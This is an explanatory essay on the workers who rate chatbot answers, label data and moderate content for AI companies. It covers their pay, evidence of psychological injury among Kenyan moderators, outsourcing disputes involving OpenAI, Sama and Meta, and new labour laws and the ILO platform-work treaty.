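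In October 2026, DiPLab, which researches platform labour, and Reversing.Works, which does technical analysis to support union action, published a study based on interviews with 35 Outlier workers in Europe. The workers' tasks included scoring a chatbot's answers to real queries, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026). InstructGPT's raters did essentially the same work four years earlier. Most of those interviewed had university degrees, Carrer reports. They usually had about 20 minutes per task, and their pay was halved if they took longer. One former worker, who used the name Clara, recalled rushing from one task to the next before other workers could take it.

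Other companies have recently used similar workers. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinationals, cites reports from September 2025 that workers improving Google's Gemini models at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic lost their jobs after complaining about pay and conditions. It also describes a January 2026 strike in Dublin at Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training.

Scale AI agrees with Miceli that people are still needed. It commissioned a report from the consultancy Oxford Economics that presents annotators as important to AI's growth (Combs, 2025, *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'*). Scale AI sells human labels, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the workers' own accounts also support it, and laboratories probably wouldn't keep paying for ratings they could get free from a model.

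It is harder to say whether the need is growing, because demand has shifted. AFP reports that as chatbots improve, developers want people who can judge answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) describes a shortage of low-skilled tasks as developers turn from large datasets to smaller, better ones. Mushro, who is affiliated with the data firm Sapien AI, bases this on changes in how developers train models, not on a count of jobs. The paper's survey of 30 Latin American workers is consistent with this, since respondents often complained that work was infrequent. Total spending on human ratings could be rising while the work available to someone in Caracas or Nairobi falls.

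### What raters earn

The move to specialists has raised pay at the top. AFP found specialists earning $30 to $50 an hour on Outlier, while Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, paid about one cent for some tasks. At that rate, a worker has to finish a task every 18 seconds to make $2 an hour. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* that gig terms are also spreading to doctors and lawyers.

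A high hourly rate at Outlier doesn't guarantee a decent income, because the company doesn't pay workers for the time they spend waiting. The European workers recalled recruitment campaigns promising up to $30 or $40 an hour, but they made about €1,200 a month on average, 30% less than the cost of living. At $30 an hour, someone would earn that in roughly 45 hours of paid tasks, a little over a quarter of a full-time month. Thirty-five interviews can show how this happens, but they are too few to establish a reliable average for the platform.

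The American survey found the same problem. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours would lower the median worker's effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight to about $11.80. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. A union ran the survey and may have reached discontented workers more easily, so these shares could be too high. The respondents also included people who rate search results, not only chatbots.

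Pay is far lower elsewhere. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that 680 workers earned an average of about $59 a month from platforms and worked 12.3 hours a week, or roughly $1.10 an hour. An earlier rating of 15 platforms, including Scale AI, surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries and found that pay averaged $2.15 an hour, including unpaid time, according to Outsource Accelerator. These figures cover data work in general, so they don't show what people earn for rating chatbots.

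AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that Outlier pays much more in Europe and the United States than in poorer countries. The gap is big enough to support a black market in European accounts, so some workers recorded as European may be working elsewhere. This makes it hard to check any claim that rating has moved to rich countries.

Specialists have joined this workforce without replacing its low-paid workers. Their higher pay makes it less accurate to describe chatbots as the product of people earning $2 an hour, but much of the specialists' work is to make answers correct rather than safe.

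### Whether they still see disturbing material

The evidence is thinnest on this question. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, some of whom had to identify violent or sensitive answers. In August 2026 Casilli told Democracy Now! that data workers still flag material that developers don't want a model to reproduce, a process he calls "machine unlearning". These accounts are good evidence that the work continues, but they can't show how common it is.

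Secrecy makes this question harder to answer. In a clip from *In the Belly of AI*, Faustine Makira, a former data worker in Kenya, describes nightmares, anxiety and depression after watching footage of murders and rapes. She still needs therapy. Makira doesn't name her employers or their clients because she signed a non-disclosure agreement and believes breaking it could put her in prison for more than ten years. Viewers therefore can't tell whether her labels were used for a chatbot, a social network or something else.

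Much of the worst exposure to disturbing material probably has little to do with chatbots. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study done with a content moderators' union, found moderation operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, run by 17 major firms mostly for North American and European clients. Training chatbots with AI feedback would not spare those workers. Casilli has also met people who had to go through bloody images to train AI for surgery, and he says labelling car accidents for self-driving cars can be traumatic too.

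Automation has probably reduced the amount of disturbing text that people read to train each new chatbot model. An AI rater can compare 182,831 pairs of answers to harmful prompts without anyone reading them, and OpenAI needed 518 human-labelled answers for its rules, compared with thousands for the older method. But a company that releases more models, in more languages and with images and video, could still need as many people as before. Someone also has to test the safeguards. This is unlikely to traumatise anyone when the filter is for chemical weapons, but someone testing a child abuse filter has to write or read requests about child abuse.

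Good evidence therefore supports Miceli's claims that people are still needed and that many are badly paid. Her claim that they are harmed for the sake of chatbot users was well supported for 2021, but the evidence for 2026 is scattered testimony, and nobody outside the AI laboratories can say how many workers it applies to.

### The World Bank's estimate

Miceli told the Weizenbaum Institute that a 2023 World Bank report estimates there are between 150 and 430 million data workers, and that this is probably close to the true number. She gives the same figures in the trailer for *In the Belly of AI*.

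The World Bank was counting all online gig workers, including freelance programmers, designers and translators. AlgorithmWatch gives the estimate as 154 to 435 million people, which is between 4.4% and 12.5% of the world's labour force. If all of them were data workers, as many as one worker in eight would be labelling data for AI, which is hard to believe. The mistake appears both in an interview and in *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), where Miceli and colleagues apply the percentages to people who do small data tasks online.

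Casilli told Democracy Now! that he was "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank's estimates, though his own are also large, at about 160 million people in 2021 and more since. Posada gave Hendrix an example of why the categories matter. An Oxford study of online labour in general, including design and programming, had found many workers in countries such as India, the Philippines and Bangladesh. When a colleague of Posada's looked only at web traffic to data-work platforms, Venezuela stood out, and it became the subject of Posada's research.

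The World Bank's figure counts online gig workers, so it would also have missed employees of outsourcing firms, including the Sama workers in Nairobi whose case made Miceli's argument famous. Growth in online gig work doesn't show that the need for data workers is growing either, since more freelance designers would also raise the total.

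## Who is responsible for the workers, and what has been done

Miceli thinks the main problem with data work is outsourcing itself, "because nobody feels responsible if things go south". For example, she said in the Weizenbaum Institute interview that when workers on the Nairobi team asked for compensation, Sama told them the material came from OpenAI, and OpenAI said it had hired Sama and didn't know the workers.

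She was paraphrasing both companies. Her paraphrase of OpenAI matches what the company told TIME in 2023, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Her paraphrase of Sama is harder to confirm, because in its public replies about care Sama has mostly defended the counselling it offered.

Meta takes the same position as OpenAI in a much bigger dispute, denying that it employed the people who moderated Facebook from Nairobi. Muthoni (2026) reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that Meta and the outsourcing firms Sama and Majorel also say professionals at the workplace looked after the moderators' mental health.

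The companies' main evidence is the formal arrangement, in which the outsourcing firm hires and pays the workers. They also have some evidence of care for workers, since a schedule that one former Sama worker filed in court sets aside 28 minutes of a seven-hour shift for well-being. The workers' case is mostly about control. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) report in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* that the moderators argue Meta is responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it.

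In the ChatGPT work, control was split. OpenAI chose the passages and wrote the categories, while Sama set the wages and arranged the counselling. OpenAI couldn't give Sama's workers an hour off for counselling, but it could have refused to pay until Sama showed that they were getting it. OpenAI's auditors already checked whether vendors' labels were correct, so it would not have been strange to ask the company to check on counselling too. Its power to withhold payment seems a better reason for holding OpenAI partly responsible than its profit from the work.

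Non-disclosure agreements made it harder for workers to get outside help. Miceli told Dachwitz that some had not sought psychological or legal advice because they had heard that doing so would break their agreement. In *Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli and Dinika describe a woman who could tell her psychotherapist only that she worked for a call centre, which gave the therapist little to work with. A court might well refuse to enforce an agreement against someone who confided in a therapist, but that is little help to a worker who believes the threat and stays silent.

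### Evidence of psychological injury

The largest body of medical evidence comes from a suit that about 185 former Facebook moderators brought against Meta and its contractors. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with conditions that included severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety and depression. Citing court records, Odongo (2026) reports in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that 81% of those Kanyanya assessed had severe or extremely severe PTSD. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. According to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*, Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work and concluded that it was the main cause of their conditions.

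The reported findings call for caution because the moderators are suing for damages, and the findings include neither a comparison group nor any measurement from before they took the job. Some moderators had other possible sources of trauma. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who comes from Tigray in Ethiopia, had to review footage of the war there and sometimes recognised the people in it. That must have made the job worse for her, but it also makes the effects of the job hard to separate from those of the war. The moderators had also lost their jobs by the time Kanyanya saw them.

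Selection bias is less of a problem than it looks, though. The suit began largely as a dispute over a mass dismissal, so many people probably joined because they were out of work, whether or not they were ill. Even if none of the plaintiffs who weren't assessed had severe PTSD, about 60% of the whole group would have had it. The diagnoses are strong evidence that many of these moderators were seriously ill and fairly good evidence that the work contributed, but they don't show how common such illness is among moderators in general.

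Surveys don't supply that rate either. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) reports that the labour rights group Equidem surveyed 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya in 2025 and recorded 60 incidents of psychological harm, including panic attacks and substance dependence. One worker could account for several incidents, so fewer than 60 workers may have been harmed. Miceli et al. collected 577 questionnaires from people doing small data tasks in nine European countries, alongside interviews and focus groups. They report that content moderators often described damage to their mental health, and they mention burnout, psychotic episodes and at least one suicide. But most of their respondents were not moderators, and the summary gives no figure for those who were. To measure how much illness the work causes, someone would have to follow moderators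 and similar people in other jobs over time.

All of this concerns social media, where moderators in Nairobi had under a minute to judge each item, often a video of real violence. It would be a mistake to apply the 81% to the workers who read text for OpenAI, about whom there is much less evidence. Four of these workers spoke to TIME, and Miceli said in 2024 that her team was working with five former Sama workers, who had told her that their PTSD kept them from going back to the job or finding another. Five people would be about 10% to 14% of a team of 36 to 51, which is a lot for one short project. But these are the workers' own accounts, without a psychiatrist's assessment, and some of the five may be the same people TIME interviewed.

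### What Miceli wants, and what it would cost

*Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention* (Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, 2026) calls for limits on agreements that stop workers from discussing their work or organising. This is the easiest of Miceli's demands to meet. Clients and outsourcing firms could exempt conversations with therapists, lawyers and labour inspectors now and lose almost nothing, since these people already have duties of confidentiality. Letting workers talk freely to one another is a bigger step, because it could expose unreleased products.

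Psychological care is affordable too. If OpenAI had paid for each of three dozen workers in Nairobi to spend an hour a week with a counsellor, at the $12.50 an hour it paid Sama, their time would have cost $450 a week, or about $9,000 over the project's roughly 20 weeks. That is 6% of the $150,000 at which OpenAI valued the partnership, not counting the counsellor's fee. It is less clear whether counselling works when workers go straight back to the same material. Du and Okolo suggest blurring images and letting workers move to other tasks. Rotating workers would cost more in training and expose more people to less of the material each, which reduces the total harm only if each person's harm grows faster than their exposure.

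Miceli's demand that pay reflect the value of the work falls mainly on clients, because an outsourcing firm that raises its prices alone can lose its orders. Luciana, the data worker in Spain, describes Apple playing such firms off against each other to get lower prices. Workers can lose their jobs when a large client leaves. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta did not leave over wages; it said that Sama fell short of its standards. But a client that left to avoid higher wages would do the same harm to workers.

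This risk also explains why workers want stable contracts, which an outsourcing firm can offer only if its clients commit to longer orders or pay to leave early. Three months' pay for all 1,108 people would be about $1 million at the average pay economists found in their trial at Sama. Wages have probably risen since, so the figure would be higher now, but still small for Meta. Clients would mainly lose flexibility, and they may hire fewer people if they have to pay to leave.

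Miceli also wants governments to enforce international labour standards, but a country that enforces strict rules when its competitors don't can lose clients to them. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has in effect taken Meta's side. If many countries enforced the same standard, clients would have less reason to move. This is the best argument for working through a treaty, even though that is slow.

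Organising across borders has a similar purpose, and workers can start it without waiting for a government, but they take most of the risk. Miceli told Dachwitz that a content moderator at Telus, an outsourcing firm in Essen, suffered retaliation after testifying to the German parliament in 2023. Du and Okolo report that moderators in Turkey alleged that a firm working for TikTok fired them for trying to form a union. Migrants who lose their jobs can also lose their visas.

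Her most modest proposal is for her own profession. Academics buy data work too, often through platforms that pay by the task, and in 2024 her group was drafting guidelines for them. She hoped to get the guidelines into the ethics codes of the German Research Foundation and the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest association for computer science. Universities already have ethics boards that review how researchers treat the people they interview, and these boards could review the treatment of data workers too. To pay workers more, researchers would need larger grants or have to settle for fewer labels. Academic orders are probably a small part of the market, so the direct effect would be small, but academics who pay workers fairly would be in a stronger position to criticise companies like OpenAI.

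She has also called for boycotts of companies behind unjust or harmful AI systems. This proposal seems more likely to backfire, since a client that loses customers will order less data work.

### Kenya's parliament and courts

In July 2023, former workers on the ChatGPT project petitioned Kenya's parliament over their conditions. OpenAI was responding to this petition in its comments to ITWeb Africa. A petition can lead to an inquiry or a new law, but it cannot itself award compensation. Neither Muthoni nor Odongo mentions any result in their accounts of the Kenyan disputes three years later.

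The court cases have gone further, and all of the main ones are against Meta and its contractors, not OpenAI. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued in May 2022 over working conditions at Sama. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, and their group later grew to about 185. Also in March, a court suspended the moderators' dismissal, and in April a judge ruled that Kenya's employment court could hear the case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* reports that the two sides agreed to mediation in August, but the talks stalled in October. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that nobody could sue it in Kenya because it was not based there.

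These rulings settle only where the moderators can sue, not whether Meta was in effect their employer or owes them anything. In November 2026 the dispute was still over whether Meta could disclaim responsibility for workers it had never formally employed, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*. By then the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The workers had also won interim orders requiring Sama and Meta to keep paying salaries, but a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* says the companies disobeyed them.

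Each moderator in the case against Meta is claiming 80 million Kenyan shillings, or roughly $620,000, according to News Central. One such award would be three times the total value of OpenAI's contracts with Sama. The threat of awards that large would give clients a much stronger reason than bad publicity does to check how workers are cared for.

It could also give them a reason to stay out of Kenya. Gathimba reports that in a separate case, about hate speech during the Tigray war rather than moderators' working conditions, the High Court accepted jurisdiction over Meta because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the case began. A cautious lawyer might conclude that the next centre should be in another country.

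*COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, by Omelo and Nyarianya, reports that a Kenyan court ruled in June 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace. Two months later, Muthoni reported a new suit, more closely related to AI training, by 30 of Sama's former workers. They say they labelled images and audio for Meta, including recordings from its smart glasses, and that some of the material showed the sexual abuse of minors. They want the court to declare their non-disclosure agreement void. If they win, other workers may find it easier to give evidence, and outsiders may learn more about what people now see while training AI.

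### New laws in Europe and a new treaty

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps and websites. It presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only a human may decide to suspend or fire these workers, and that platforms must give them a private channel to communicate and organise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that all but four missed it.

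The directive could matter a great deal to data workers on European platforms, because anyone who counts as an employee is entitled to the minimum wage. The workers Miceli and her colleagues surveyed earned a median of only €20 to €25 a month, though for most this was a side income. But the directive would not have helped the Nairobi team, who worked outside the EU and already had an employer.

A second European law comes closer to Miceli's complaint about clients. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and act on them. The EU cut it back sharply in 2026, and it now covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the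 Official Journal*. The biggest American AI companies probably earn enough to qualify. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, but the EU dropped its common rules on when victims can sue, leaving this mainly to national law. Companies don't have to comply until July 2029, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. The treaty covers online data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). It binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it could not have been in force by December 2026.

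The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) tells governments to divide responsibility between platforms and any intermediaries in a subcontracting chain. This should make it harder for a platform such as Outlier to avoid responsibility by using a subcontractor. The treaty does much less about a client such as OpenAI, because it classes whoever orders the work as a "recipient or requestor" and gives them no duties of their own. Sama would count as a platform only if it organised the work using automated decision-making systems. The article on health and safety lets governments assign responsibilities to "other relevant actors", which could include clients, but governments don't have to use it that way.

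Miceli and her co-authors had asked for several changes to the draft, and the final text meets few of them. They wanted it to mention mental health explicitly, but it refers only to occupational diseases and other injuries to health. It doesn't limit non-disclosure agreements, and one clause requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. It also doesn't require platforms to pay for training or waiting time. Workers do gain a right to have a person review an automated decision that denies them money they are owed, which partly meets the report's request for reviews of rejected tasks. They can also leave work that they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their health, though national courts will have to decide whether that covers a queue of abuse videos.

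### Worker associations and the results of the Inquiry

*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT pressing their demands together in Nairobi in 2023. In May of that year, they had voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. According to Miceli and Dinika, the union shares advice and resources with Turkopticon, a group that supports workers on Amazon's task platform. Kenyan workers also founded the Data Labelers Association. These groups ease workers' isolation and give them a public voice, but neither Miceli and Dinika nor Du and Okolo report that any of them has yet won a pay agreement from a major AI company.

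In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* (2025), Miceli writes about the people she had studied, "Their working conditions didn’t change because of my research."

The clearest material result of the Data Workers' Inquiry is still the money that paid for 11 stranded women to travel home from Nairobi. The project also supported workers at Telus in Germany when they founded a works council, helped organise the launch of the Data Labelers Association, and brought data workers to testify at the European Parliament. It's hard to say how much difference the project made in these cases, because the workers at Telus and in Kenya had themselves decided to organise. Going back over their experiences for the research retraumatised some participants, and Miceli brought in a trauma therapist later than she now thinks she should have. She writes that the project could not change the conditions in which most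 data workers live, and that the solidarity it could offer them "felt thin".
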